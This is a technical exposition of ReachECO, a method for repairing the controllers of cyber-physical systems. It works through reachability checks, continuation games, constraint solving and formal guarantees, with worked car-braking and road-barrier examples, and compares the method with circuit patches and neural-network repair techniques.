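Kresse and colleagues named their repair method *ReachECO* after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to make small corrections to a finished circuit. Its forward pass computes the boxes that the current controller can reach, one control step at a time. When a box fails, a backward search looks for the latest box from which other actions would have kept the system safe and records those actions as a constraint. The tool then changes the controller to satisfy the constraint and resumes the forward pass.

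### Testing a single step

At every box B, the forward pass tests the action a that the controller takes there. The action is *one-step safe* if

- Tube(B, a) does not overlap the unsafe set, and
- Post(B, a), a box that encloses every possible state at the next reading, does not overlap the known part of the losing set.

The second condition rejects actions that cause no immediate collision but make a later one unavoidable. The tube may still cross known losing states between readings, because a state is losing only if the controller has to choose an action there, and it does not choose again until the next reading.

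The test's accuracy depends on how much of the losing set the tool has identified. If the tool has identified only the unsafe states, the test accepts the same actions as the simple filter that could not keep the coasting car safe. If it had identified the whole losing set, looking one step ahead would always be enough, because every state outside the set has an action that leads to another state outside it. When part of the set is still unidentified, the backward search compensates by looking further ahead.

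### Obligations

When a box fails, the tool creates an *obligation* (B, h) to find actions that keep every state in B safe for the next h control steps. At first h is 1, so the tool only has to find another action that passes the one-step test. If it finds none, it replaces the obligation with one for the parent box and raises h by one, so that the new search covers both the step into the failing box and the step that failed.

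The search takes three attempts for the coasting car, which starts 9 metres behind with a closing speed of 40 m/s. Each box here is a single state, to keep the numbers simple.

| Starting state | Steps required | Result of full braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5, v = −30 | 1 | p = −1 | fails |
| p = 5, v = −40 | 2 | p = 1.5, then p = −1 | fails |
| p = 9, v = −40 | 3 | p = 5.5, then 3, then 1.5 | succeeds |

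All three searches end 0.3 seconds into the run, by which time the original car had crashed. In the successful search, the car's relative velocity rises from −40 m/s to −30, then −20, then −10 m/s.

Most searches end sooner than this. In the benchmark where a car steers past two obstacles, Kresse and colleagues counted 1,358 one-step searches, 88 two-step searches and seven three-step searches. In their spacecraft docking benchmark, the tool went back to a parent box 21 times because no action it tried at the failing box kept the tube safe.

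The term "obligation" has a related meaning in IC3, an algorithm that proves that a system never reaches a bad state. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) describes an IC3 obligation (q, i) as the task of proving that the states q are unreachable within i transitions, which the algorithm does by working backwards through their predecessors. IC3 has to show that nothing leads to q because it treats the system as fixed, whereas ReachECO can change the controller, so it assumes that the system may reach B and looks for a safe way to continue.

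### The continuation game

A box contains many states, and its successor can spread over several policy cells. The search therefore has to find actions for more than one possible future. For an obligation (B₀, h), it has to establish that

- some action a₀ is one-step safe from B₀,
- for every successor box B₁, some action a₁ is one-step safe from B₁,
- for every successor box B₂ of each B₁, some action a₂ is one-step safe from B₂,

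and so on until it has covered h steps.

The alternation between "some" and "every" reflects what the controller can observe. It must take one action for the whole of B₀, which lies in a single policy cell, but at the next reading it detects which cell the system has entered and can take a different action in each. The search is therefore like a two-player game, the *continuation game*, in which the tool picks an action and an imaginary opponent picks the successor box. The tool wins if it can respond to every move for h steps.

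In the earlier example, the cars start 8.9 to 9.1 metres behind, closing at 39.5 to 40.5 m/s. After two steps of full braking, the gap is between 2.8 and 3.2 metres. If a cell boundary lies at 3 metres, the box splits there, and the tool needs a safe action for each half. Full braking works for both here. But a car heading straight for an obstacle might have to steer left from one half of a box and right from the other, so no fixed sequence of actions would be safe for the whole box.

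### Storing all the safe actions

When the search succeeds, Kresse and colleagues store every safe continuation it has found, rather than a single winning sequence such as full braking three times. They arrange the continuations in a graph whose nodes each hold a box, the number of steps still to cover and a list of safe actions. Each action leads to the nodes for its successor boxes, which have one step fewer to cover. The graph and the time step of its first box together form a *repair constraint*.

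If the tool can choose from 11 accelerations, evenly spaced from −100 to 100 m/s², the first two levels of the graph for the coasting car are as follows.

| First action | State at the next reading | Second actions in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | p = 5.5, v = −30 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| 80 | p = 5.4, v = −32 | 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| 60 | p = 5.3, v = −34 | 80, 100 |

With a first action of 40 or less, the car crashes within three steps whatever it does next, so the graph leaves these actions out.

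A controller satisfies the constraint if it takes a listed action at the first box and at every later box its actions can lead to. Branches it never enters do not matter. For example, if it brakes at 60 first, it then has to brake at 80 or more, but after full braking an action of 20 is enough. The original controller brakes fully whenever the gap is below 6 metres, which satisfies the second and third levels in all three rows, so only its action at 9 metres has to change.

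The alternatives are useful because a policy cell can take only one action, and a later failure may restrict the same cell in a different way. Finite games offer a precedent. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) describes solving a safety game on a finite graph by repeatedly removing the actions that let the opponent force the system out of the safe region. The remaining actions form a unique maximal strategy, which lists every safe action at every state.

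Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, measured how much it helps to keep many strategies instead of one. They ran their tool on about 1,400 benchmark games with several goals each. It was about as efficient as an established solver when given all the goals at the start, but much faster when the goals were added one at a time, and this advantage grew with the number of goals. Repair constraints are also added one at a time, as the forward pass finds new failures.

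The maximal strategy of a finite game contains only actions that are safe forever, whereas ReachECO's graph starts from one box, covers a limited number of steps and includes only the actions that the tool has tried.

### Which actions to try

The amount of computation a search needs depends mainly on the number of candidate actions. An exhaustive three-step search over the braking car's 129 possible actions has to consider about 2.1 million sequences, even if no box splits. With 11 candidates there are 1,331 sequences, and with one candidate there is only one.

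*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) uses a similar search to block dangerous moves in video games. It gives the general worst case as nᴴ paths for n actions and H steps. If the braking car may start up to 100 metres behind, some of its searches must cover at least 11 steps. With 11 candidate actions at each step, there could be 285 billion sequences. Kresse and colleagues found the list of 11 infeasible at this size, so they used full braking as the only candidate.

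An exhaustive search tries every action, but it can still fail when a safe action exists. The tool tests whole boxes of states and over-approximates their successors, so it rejects an action if even one unreachable corner of the over-approximation touches the losing set.

A short list can also miss actions that fall between its entries. At 9 metres, the coasting car has to brake at just over 72.5 m/s², but the weakest suitable entry in the list is 80, so the change is slightly larger than necessary. In a narrow passage between two obstacles, the list might contain no suitable action. A list can also leave out a whole type of manoeuvre. For the car with two obstacles, Kresse and colleagues allowed three sizes of steering correction in each direction and the two extreme steering actions, but no change in acceleration. If braking were the only way to avoid a collision, the search would find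 no safe action.

Trying only a *single backup action* at each box, which may differ from box to box, makes deep searches practical. In the docking benchmark, a simple backup controller steers towards the docking point at 0.15 m/s, and the search tries the thrust this controller outputs at each box. For the braking car, full braking is always the safest action, so the search finds a continuation whenever one exists, except where the bounds are too loose to prove it safe. But the repaired controller may brake harder than necessary. For most plants, no single manoeuvre is always best, and the search fails wherever the chosen manoeuvre fails.

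Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, show a problem with judging safety by one backup manoeuvre. They simulated a robot in a corridor that had to reach a goal while an obstacle repeatedly swept through. Its backup manoeuvre was to retreat into a side pocket. One filter, model predictive shielding, let the original controller act only if the robot could follow it for a single update and then retreat safely. This left the original controller in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and the robot never reached the goal. Another filter, gatekeeper, also considered retreating later, because in some states an immediate retreat fails but the robot could carry on for a while and then retreat safely. Gatekeeper left the original controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached the goal.

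ReachECO's backward search avoids part of this problem because it tries the backup from the latest box first and moves to an earlier one only if that fails. The original controller therefore runs for as long as possible. Gatekeeper also tries the latest switching time first, but it accepts a retreat only if the robot reaches a place where it can stay safely forever. ReachECO only requires the backup to get past the step that failed.

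### Why surviving a few steps is not enough

Suppose the list of candidates also contains an acceleration of 50. If the coasting car brakes at 50 in the first step and fully afterwards, it passes through these states:

- p = 5.25, v = −35
- p = 2.25, v = −25
- p = 0.25, v = −15

The car does not crash during the three steps, so the graph contains this sequence. But it now needs 1.125 metres to stop and has only 0.25, so it crashes in the fourth step. The crash was already unavoidable at the first of these states, where the car needed 6.125 metres to stop.

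ReachECO is quite likely to pick such a sequence because, among the controllers that satisfy its constraints, it favours those closest to the original. For a car that used to coast, this favours the weakest braking in the graph. The resumed forward pass then finds the new collision. A new search goes back through the same states to the start, where it now has to cover four steps, and it excludes the 50. The table shows which first actions pass as the required number of steps grows, if the search may use any acceleration up to 100.

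| Steps required from p = 9, v = −40 | First actions that pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 40 |
| 4 | above 71.4 |
| 5 or more | above 72.5 |

From five steps on, the game gives the exact answer, because a car that survives that long can stop.

Filters that look a fixed number of steps ahead have no such correction, so an agent that starts in a safe state can still end up in an unsafe one, as *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses the safety of an agent's actions between decision points, and recommends a horizon longer than the distance between two neighbouring decision points. ReachECO does not need to estimate a horizon, because each failure determines how far back it searches, but it needs extra rounds of repair as a result.

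Another remedy is to impose a condition on the last state. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a controller that repeatedly plans a limited number of steps ahead. It accepts a plan only if braking as hard as possible from the last planned state would stop the system without a collision, which it checks with an approximate formula for the braking distance. The same condition would reject the car's sequence at once, because the car has 0.25 metres left and needs 1.125 metres to stop. ReachECO can also use such a formula if an engineer supplies it as part of the losing set, but otherwise it has to learn from its failures.

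### Adding to the losing set

A failed search can show that a box is lost, but only if the successors of every repair action lie entirely inside the known part of the losing set. This condition is stricter than the one-step test, which an action fails if its successor touches any known losing state. Some boxes therefore fail the search without being proved lost.

The last box in the chain from the coasting car's failed proof has gaps of 1.3 to 1.7 metres and closing speeds of 29.5 to 30.5 m/s. Full braking leads to gaps between −1.25 and −0.75 metres, and weaker actions lead to worse collisions, so no action prevents a collision from any state in the box. If the policy cell around it covers gaps up to 2 metres and closing speeds of 29 to 34 m/s, even the slowest and most distant car in the cell ends the step at −0.4 metres under full braking, so the tool adds the whole cell.

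The tool next considers the parent box, with gaps of 4.85 to 5.15 metres. Full braking from there leads into the cell that the tool has just added, so the parent box is also lost once the search has ruled out the successors of the other actions. The cell around the box is harder to prove lost. Suppose it covers gaps of 4 to 6 metres and speeds of 39 to 44 m/s. Its slowest and most distant car brakes to a gap of 2.6 metres at 29 m/s, which is outside the region already known to be lost. That car still needs 4.2 metres to stop, so it is lost too, but the tool cannot prove this yet. It therefore adds only the box and may add the rest of the cell in a later round.

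After these additions, the tool only has to search one step ahead, instead of following the coasting car for three steps to its collision. Coasting from 9 metres leads to a known losing box, so it fails the one-step test, while full braking passes.

*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) uses the same idea for agents that plan while they move. A state is safe if any of its successors is safe, but it is a dead end only if all of its successors are dead ends. Dead ends are therefore harder to establish, and the paper recommends searching for safe states instead. But when a search for safety fails, it has already visited the relevant states, so the agent can mark them as dead ends with little extra computation and skip them later. According to the paper, this should help most when the agent keeps returning to the same regions. ReachECO does this by design, because it repeats part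 of the forward pass after every repair.

The effect is clear in the braking benchmark, where Kresse and colleagues let the car start up to 30 metres behind the one in front. From 30 metres, a car closing at about 77 m/s can only just stop in time, and doing so takes nearly eight control steps. Without additions to the losing set, the tool ran many searches three to seven steps deep. The additions eliminated many of these, which shortened the run time. When the tool had the exact losing set from the start, it needed only one-step searches.

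Additions do not alter the graphs the tool has already stored, so an old constraint can still list an action that the tool has since identified as fatal, such as braking at 60 from 9 metres. If the controller takes that action, the next forward pass detects the problem and triggers a new constraint.

### States that only the original action can save

In each policy cell, the repaired controller may keep its original action or switch to one of the repair actions. But Kresse and colleagues define the losing set using only the repair actions, so if the original action is not among them, the tool can classify a state as lost even though the unchanged controller is safe there.

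Suppose the only repair actions are 0 and 50, and the original controller brakes fully at short distances. A car 2.5 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s is then safe, because full braking stops it with half a metre to spare. With only the repair actions, however, braking at 50 leaves a gap of 0.75 metres at 15 m/s, and coasting leaves 0.5 metres at 20 m/s. From both states, both repair actions end in a collision within one more step. If a backward search restricted to the repair actions reaches the 2.5-metre state, the tool therefore adds it to the losing set.

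From then on, the tool rejects every action that leads to that state, such as coasting from 4.5 metres at the same speed. If the state was wrongly marked as losing, the tool may change a controller that was already safe, or return "unknown" when it finds no way around the marked region. This mistake cannot make it certify an unsafe controller, since a larger losing set only makes the one-step test stricter.

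The problem doesn't arise in the braking benchmark because the repair actions always include full braking, and no original action is safer than that. It can arise in the steering benchmark, where every repair action changes the steering and the original steering might be the only safe choice in some cell. The tool could avoid the mismatch by also checking each cell's original action before it declares a box lost, which would take one more successor computation per box.

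## Combining the constraints into one controller, and what is guaranteed

Each repair constraint deals with one failure, but the repaired controller has to satisfy all of them. Two constraints can clash because the controller takes a single action in each policy cell, and boxes from different failures may lie in the same cell. The braking car's constraints cannot clash if full braking is among the repair actions, because constant full braking satisfies them all. A clash requires two manoeuvres that are each safe in one place and unsafe in another, such as steering left and steering right.

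### Two cars and a barrier

Suppose a car drives along a road 6 metres wide. In each control step it moves 10 metres forward, and the controller shifts it 1 metre left, 1 metre right or not at all. A barrier 20 metres ahead blocks the road within 1 metre of the centre line. The car starts either 1.5 metres left of the centre line (the "left car") or 1.5 metres right of it (the "right car"). Five policy cells matter in this example.

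| Cell | Distance along the road | Sideways position | Original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 1 to 3 m left of centre | right |
| B | 0 m | 1 to 3 m right of centre | left |
| C | 10 m | within 1 m of centre | left |
| D | 10 m | 1 to 3 m left of centre | straight |
| E | 10 m | 1 to 3 m right of centre | straight |

The original controller steers both cars towards the centre, so after one step both are in cell C, half a metre on either side of the line. It then steers left. The left car passes the barrier with half a metre to spare, but the right car hits it.

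The forward pass finds the collision, and the backward search finds one action that prevents it, steering right in C. This becomes the first constraint. Once the tool has changed the controller to satisfy it, the left car crashes instead. To save the left car, the controller would have to steer left in C, which the first constraint forbids.

The tool therefore goes back one step and looks for two safe steps from the left car's starting position. It finds three ways to begin.

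| Action in A | Position at 10 m | Safe actions there |
|---|---|---|
| left | 2.5 m left, cell D | straight, right |
| straight | 1.5 m left, cell D | left, straight |
| right | 0.5 m left, cell C | left |

These continuations form the second constraint. The tool now needs a controller that satisfies both.

### The encoding

Kresse and colleagues write this as a problem with yes-or-no variables and give it to CP-SAT, a general-purpose constraint solver. For every cell q and every action a available there, a variable w(q, a) is 1 if the controller takes a in q. For every node v in the constraint graphs, a variable y(v) is 1 if the node is *active*, meaning that the controller has to respect it. There are four rules:

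- Each cell takes exactly one action, so the values w(q, a) for a cell add up to 1.
- The first node of every constraint is active.
- If a node is active, its cell takes one of the safe actions stored at the node.
- If a node is active and its cell takes action a, all the nodes that a leads to are active too.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. The first constraint has a single node, which is active and allows only one action, so w(C, right) = 1 and w(C, left) = 0. The first node of the second constraint is also active. If the controller steered right in A, the node for the left car in C would become active and require w(C, left) = 1, which contradicts w(C, left) = 0. The controller must therefore steer left or go straight in A. Either action leads to cell D, where the original action, straight, is safe in both cases.

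Two controllers that keep D's original action remain, and the solver returns the one closer to the original controller. For a differentiable weightless controller, the distance is the sum over all cells of the change in the bit count that determines the action. If left, straight and right are one unit apart, driving straight in A changes the original action by one unit and steering left changes it by two, so the solver returns the controller that drives straight in A. In the repaired controller, the left car drives straight past the barrier and the right car swerves towards the centre and back.

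The second constraint still contains a node that requires steering left in C, but this node is inactive because the left car no longer reaches C.

To save time, Kresse and colleagues first let the solver change only the cells that appear in constraints from the current round of repair. If that fails, the solver may also change cells from earlier constraints. It has 60 seconds to look for the closest controller. The tool then accepts the best one found.

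### Why this needs a solver

Finding any controller that satisfies all the constraints can be hard, even if it need not be the closest one, because the encoding can express 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable becomes a cell with the actions "true" and "false". Each condition becomes a constraint whose first action selects one of the condition's three parts. That action leads to a box in the cell for that part's variable, where only the matching value is safe. A controller that satisfies all the constraints then solves the 3-SAT problem.

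The difficulty arises because different states share a cell. Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem studied a related problem in *Program Repair as a Game* (2005). They replace a suspicious expression in a faulty program with an unknown value and treat choosing this value as a game against the program's inputs. The repair must add no new variables, so the value may depend only on the program's current state and input. Deciding whether such a repair exists is NP-complete for general specifications. For invariants, which only require that the program never enters a bad state, their method always finds a repair if there is one.

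Avoiding a collision is an invariant too, but a controller with policy cells reads only the cell, not the exact state. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) studies systems with random transitions in which the controller also sees only a coarse observation. It proves that deciding whether a controller without memory can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) searches for such controllers with a similar encoding, in which states with the same observation must get the same action.

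Intersecting the lists of allowed actions takes less computation, but it may leave no actions. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, do this for games in which both players move at the same time. They compute a set of winning strategies for each goal and combine the sets. If the sets do not conflict, every strategy in the combination achieves all the goals. Conflicts were rare in their experiments, but the method can fail even when a joint strategy exists. When ReachECO finds a conflict, it goes back and searches for other continuations.

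### What happens when the constraints clash

If the joint search succeeds, the tool updates the controller and *commits* the new constraints, keeping them for later rounds. If the constraints clash, the tool may *backtrack*, replacing some of them with searches that start one step earlier. If it cannot backtrack any further, it returns "unknown".

When constraints clash, the tool's response depends on where they start. A constraint is *anchored* if its first box belongs to the initial set, so there is no earlier step to go back to. The tool first backtracks from unanchored constraints that it found in the current round. If an anchored constraint clashes with committed unanchored ones, the tool may discard the unanchored ones, but it never discards an anchored constraint.

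The system can start in any initial state, whatever the controller does. But a constraint on a later state matters only if the controller's earlier actions lead to that state, and a different controller might avoid it.

The difference appears in the road example if a parked lorry blocks cell D. The left car then has to steer right in A and left in C, so the second constraint contains only the last row of the earlier table. This contradicts the first constraint, which requires steering right in C. The tool discards the first constraint because only the second is anchored. The original controller is the closest one that satisfies the second constraint, so the tool returns to it.

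The next forward pass finds the right car's collision again, and the search again proposes steering right in C. This time, that conflicts with an anchored constraint, so the tool goes back to the right car's starting position. From there, the car can drive straight into cell E and on past the barrier. The tool changes B from left to straight and leaves the other cells unchanged, and both cars are now safe.

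If a second lorry blocks cell E, both cars have to pass through C and need opposite actions there. Both constraints are anchored, so the tool returns "unknown". In this case no controller on the given grid is safe. A cell boundary along the centre line would solve the problem, but ReachECO never changes the grid.

### Where the forward pass resumes

A repair can invalidate steps that the forward pass has already accepted. Suppose a failure at step 9 leads the tool to change the action in a cell that the system also visits at step 4. The sets computed from step 5 onwards then describe the old controller, so the pass has to resume at step 4.

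The tool also goes back if the losing set has grown, because an action that passed the one-step test may lead to a state that is now in the losing set. It does the same when it stops merging boxes in some cell. In each case, it resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect.

This can mean repeating hundreds of steps after every small repair. In their docking benchmark, Kresse and colleagues instead resume from the step where the repair search started, even if the repair might affect an earlier step. The tool therefore certifies the controller only after completing a full pass over all the initial boxes without needing a repair.

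### Soundness

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure. The first is that any controller ReachECO returns is certified safe up to the stated horizon, or for all time if the tool found a fixed point.

The proof relies on the forward pass to compute sets that contain every real trajectory, report every box that fails the one-step test, and resume early enough after every change. When the tool stops, it has therefore checked every accepted step for the final controller, and none of the tubes touches the unsafe set. At a fixed point, the guarantee also covers every later step.

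This proof depends on the equations of motion and on the code that computes the boxes and tubes. Even a rounding error in that code could leave out a reachable state, so the implementation either over-approximates floating-point results or checks that they are exact. The proof does not depend on the backward search or the constraint solver. An error in either could produce a bad repair or stop the tool from finding one, but the forward pass must still verify any repair.

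### Termination

The second theorem states that ReachECO always stops and returns either a certified controller or "unknown". Retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to stop. The theorem assumes that the numbers of initial boxes, cells, repair actions and control steps are finite, that the losing set and the list of places where merging is forbidden never shrink, and that the solver finds a controller whenever one satisfies the constraints.

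Every new constraint rules out the current controller. The tool searches for h safe steps from a box only when the current controller fails within h steps from there. Any controller that satisfies the resulting constraint passes all h steps, so the current one cannot satisfy it.

There are only finitely many controllers to rule out. Each cell either keeps its original action or takes one of the repair actions, so the number of possible controllers is at most

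(number of repair actions + 1)^(number of cells).

If the tool kept all its constraints, each successful repair would reduce the number of controllers that satisfy them, and the process would have to end. But discarding a constraint can bring back controllers that the tool had already ruled out. On the road with one lorry, the tool even returned to the original controller.

The proof therefore tracks two numbers: how many controllers satisfy the anchored constraints, and how many satisfy all the committed constraints. The road has five cells with three actions each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 controllers. (The formula gives a higher limit of 4⁵, because it counts the original action separately even when it is also a repair action.)

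| Stage, with one lorry | Satisfy the anchored constraints | Satisfy all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 243 | 243 |
| Right car: steer right in C | 243 | 81 |
| Left car's start added, first constraint discarded | 27 | 27 |
| Right car's start added | 12 | 12 |

If the tool discards no constraints, the second number falls and the first does not rise. The tool discards a constraint only when it adds an anchored one that rules out the current controller, so the first number then falls. The second number may rise when this happens, but only as many times as the first can fall, so the pair cannot keep changing forever.

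Each backward search also ends, because a box that fails at step t has finitely many ancestors and the search can go back at most t steps. The count of controllers restarts whenever the losing set grows or the tool forbids another merge, but this can happen only finitely many times.

### Completeness

The third theorem gives a condition under which the tool must succeed. It uses the abstract safety test, which a controller passes from a box B for h steps if

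- its action at B is one-step safe, and
- it passes the test for h − 1 steps from every successor box.

Suppose some controller on the same grid passes this test from every initial box over the full horizon, without merging and with the tool's final losing set. If the backward search tries every action and the assumptions of the termination theorem hold, ReachECO returns a certified controller, though not necessarily the same one.

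To prove this, call the controller that passes the test the *witness*. The witness is safe from every initial box, and an exhaustive search keeps all the witness's actions in the constraint graphs, so the witness satisfies every anchored constraint. The anchored constraints therefore never contradict each other, and every search from an initial box finds a continuation. The tool returns "unknown" only when the anchored constraints contradict each other or such a search finds no continuation, so it cannot return "unknown" here. Since the tool has to stop, it must return a controller, and by the first theorem that controller is certified safe.

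The witness may violate constraints that are not anchored. With one lorry on the road, every safe controller must steer left in C, which the first constraint forbids. If the tool could not discard that constraint, it would miss every repair.

An exhaustive search is rarely practical, but Kresse and colleagues also prove a more useful version, in which the search only has to try the witness's own action at each box the witness can reach. For the braking car, the witness can be the controller that always brakes fully, if it passes the abstract test from every initial box. A backup manoeuvre does not always supply a witness so easily. In the docking benchmark, the backup controller may output different thrusts for two boxes in the same cell, but a witness must use the same action for both.

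The theorem does not apply if the boxes are too loose for any controller to pass the abstract test, or if every safe controller takes the system through a state that the tool has wrongly marked as losing. In either case, the tool may return "unknown" even though a safe controller exists.

The theorems also guarantee little about running time. With 11 repair actions and the braking car's 6,724 cells, there can be up to 12⁶⁷²⁴ controllers, a number with 7,257 digits. Actual repairs need far fewer rounds, because one constraint usually rules out a huge number of controllers. A single call to the solver can also take too long. If the solver finds no controller in the available time, the tool may stop without a repair even though one exists, a case the theorems exclude by assumption.

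### The smallest change

ReachECO looks for a controller close to the original, but does not always find the closest. On the road without lorries, it changed two cells, A and C. Changing only B, from left to straight, would have been enough. The tool missed this repair because its first constraint requires a right turn in C, at a position that the right car would never reach if only B were changed. The tool kept this constraint because it could satisfy both it and the second one.

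After certification, the tool undoes changes in cells that the system never enters under the repaired controller. Here it undoes neither change, because the cars still pass through both changed cells.

Finding the smallest repair is hard even in some simple games. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) considers a game on a finite graph in which one player tries to reach a target and an opponent tries to prevent it. A strategy assigns one move to each of the player's positions. The task is to change as few moves as possible in a failing strategy so that it wins from every position where winning is possible. The paper proves that deciding whether k changes are enough is NP-complete.

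The proof translates another NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into such a game. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. For each point v in the network, the game has a position v₀ for the player and a position v₁ for the opponent. The player can move from v₀ to the target or to v₁. The opponent can move from v₁ to w₀ for any neighbour w of v. Under the original strategy, the player always moves from v₀ to v₁ and never to the target.

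If two points joined by a line both keep their original move, the opponent can send the game back and forth between them forever. The player must therefore change the move at one or both ends of every line, and doing so is enough to win. A triangle needs two changes, because after only one the opponent can still use the line between the other two points. In a star, where every line meets at a central point, changing the move at that point is enough.

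Gaillard and colleagues also give an exact algorithm and a greedy one. The exact algorithm picks a losing position from which the player could move directly to one that is already winning. It then compares the case where the player makes this move with the case where the player has to keep the old one. The number of cases can double with each such position. The greedy algorithm repeatedly makes the change that turns the most losing positions into winning ones. In one of their examples, it makes three changes when two would be enough.

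A rule called *MustFix* speeds up both algorithms. If the player cannot win from a position while keeping the old move there, whatever else changes, then the old move must be changed and the algorithm does not need to compare two cases. On random games with 100 positions, this rule cut the exact algorithm's average time from 150 seconds to 7.6 seconds. The greedy algorithm was almost always optimal on random games. On games built from vertex cover problems, the smallest repair had on average about 90% as many changes as the greedy one. With 80 points in the network, the exact algorithm took 23 minutes and the greedy one took 11 seconds.

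In another experiment, the team replaced about a fifth of the targets in games with 100 positions. Repairing the old strategy changed 3.5 moves on average, while computing a new one from scratch changed 10.1.

In the 2026 follow-up *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues make the games smaller before repairing them. They look for groups of positions that a single change would rescue together, and merge each group into one position, since several changes inside a group never achieve more than that one change. They prove that a smallest repair of the merged game gives a smallest repair of the original. Merging also creates new cases for the MustFix rule.

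The benefit of merging depends on how dense the network is. For sparse vertex cover problems with 1,000 points, the exact algorithm took 11 seconds on average after merging. Without merging, it exceeded the 15-minute limit on most of the sparse problems. For denser networks, even with merging, it could not handle more than 70 points within the limit.

Kresse and colleagues cite the 2023 result to explain why they accept repairs that may not be the smallest. However, its proof depends on the player having to make progress towards a target. If the player only has to avoid unsafe positions and can see the exact position, the smallest repair replaces exactly the moves that leave the winning region, so it is easy to find once that region is known. In ReachECO, the shared cells make the smallest repair hard to find.

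The game algorithms also start with the whole graph, while ReachECO builds up its game one failure at a time. Even if the solver finds the closest controller in every round, as it did on the road without lorries, the final repair can be larger than necessary.

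## Building the constraints in: patches, retraining, certificates and runtime overrides

The constraint solver returns a list of policy cells with a new action for each, and an engineer must then make the controller take those actions. This is easy for a controller built from lookup tables, because a small added circuit can correct the output in exactly those cells. An ordinary network has no such cells, and changing its weights to correct one action usually changes others. The table compares the main approaches.

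| Approach | What it needs | What else it changes | What it guarantees by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit patch | A list of cells and new actions | No action outside those cells | The new actions, exactly |
| Patch or weight edit for an ordinary network | Permitted outputs for some inputs | Nearby outputs, or outputs anywhere | Permitted outputs for those inputs |
| Retraining | Target actions or a new reward | Possibly every action | Nothing |
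| Proof by single steps | A formula or function that separates safe states from lost ones | Nothing, since it only checks | Safety for all time |
| Altering one failed run | A recording of the failure | Depends on how the change is built in | Safety in that run |
| Runtime override | A backup controller and a rule for when to use it | Only the actions it replaces | Safety, if the rule and the backup are sound |

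### An exact patch for a circuit

Kresse and colleagues keep the original controller and add a correction to its output:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + the sum of g(q, x) · Δ(q) over all repaired cells q.

For a differentiable weightless controller, π₀(x) is the bit count that the last table converts into an action. The guard g(q, x) is 1 if the state x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ(q) is a whole number stored for that cell. The original count is the same everywhere in a cell, so one stored number corrects it exactly.

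Suppose the braking car's controller coasts in the cell with gaps of 4 to 6 metres and relative velocities of −20 to −10 m/s, and the repair requires it to brake at 50 m/s² there. With the action formula used earlier, coasting corresponds to a count of 64 and braking at 50 to a count of 96, so the stored correction is +32. The thermometer encoding already supplies the bits for the guard, which is 1 when

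- p has reached 4 but not 6, and
- v has reached −20 but not −10.

Each variable contributes at most two bits to a guard. If several repaired cells share a velocity interval, the circuit tests that interval only once.

A small memory stores the corrections. With three repaired cells, their addresses are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The cells do not overlap, so at most one guard is on at a time. The circuit sets the right-hand address bit if the guard of cell 01 or cell 11 is on, and the left-hand bit if the guard of cell 10 or cell 11 is on. If no guard is on, the address is 00, where the memory holds a correction of zero. The patch runs alongside the controller and takes the same number of clock cycles, so it adds no delay. It grows with the number of repaired cells, because each one needs its own guard and memory entry.

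The patch leaves every action outside the repaired cells unchanged, but a car that brakes earlier can enter states the original car never reached, where the original actions may be unsafe. The patched controller therefore still has to pass the forward analysis.

### Patching an ordinary network

A ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions*. Within each region the same units are active, so the output is a linear function of the input. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes a method called REASSURE, which finds the linear region that contains a faulty input and adds a linear correction p(x) there. It uses a linear program to find the correction whose largest value in the region is as small as possible.

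To confine the correction, REASSURE adds a *support network* g(x), which outputs 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside it. The complete patch is

relu(p(x) + g(x) − 1) − relu(−p(x) + g(x) − 1).

Where g is 1, this expression equals p(x). Where g is 0, it is zero, provided that p(x) stays between −1 and 1.

The two-unit controller from earlier sections brakes at −10v while the relative velocity v is between −10 and 0 m/s, and this range is one linear region. Suppose an engineer requires it to brake at 20 m/s² or more throughout the range. Adding a correction of 20 + 2v is enough, and any correction with a smaller maximum would fall short. The formula uses fractions of full braking, so the correction becomes p = 0.2 + 0.02v. If the support network has a slope of 10, the added braking fades from 20 m/s² to nothing as v rises from 0 to 0.02 m/s. The controller is unchanged outside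 the region and that strip.

Fu and Li prove that such a patch exists for every faulty input and can change outputs only in the repaired region and the regions bordering it. But within the repaired region, it also changes outputs that were already correct. A car closing at 5 m/s braked at 50 m/s² before the patch, which met the requirement, and now brakes at 60 m/s². *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE considerably reduced the performance of its test networks inside the repaired regions.

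### Editing the weights

Changing existing weights avoids adding a patch, but finding the right change is NP-hard even for a single layer of a ReLU network. This is hard because a weight affects both the output within a linear region and the position of the region's boundary.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The copy with the original weights determines which units are active, and the copy with the edited weights computes the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest edit to that layer that satisfies the requirements.

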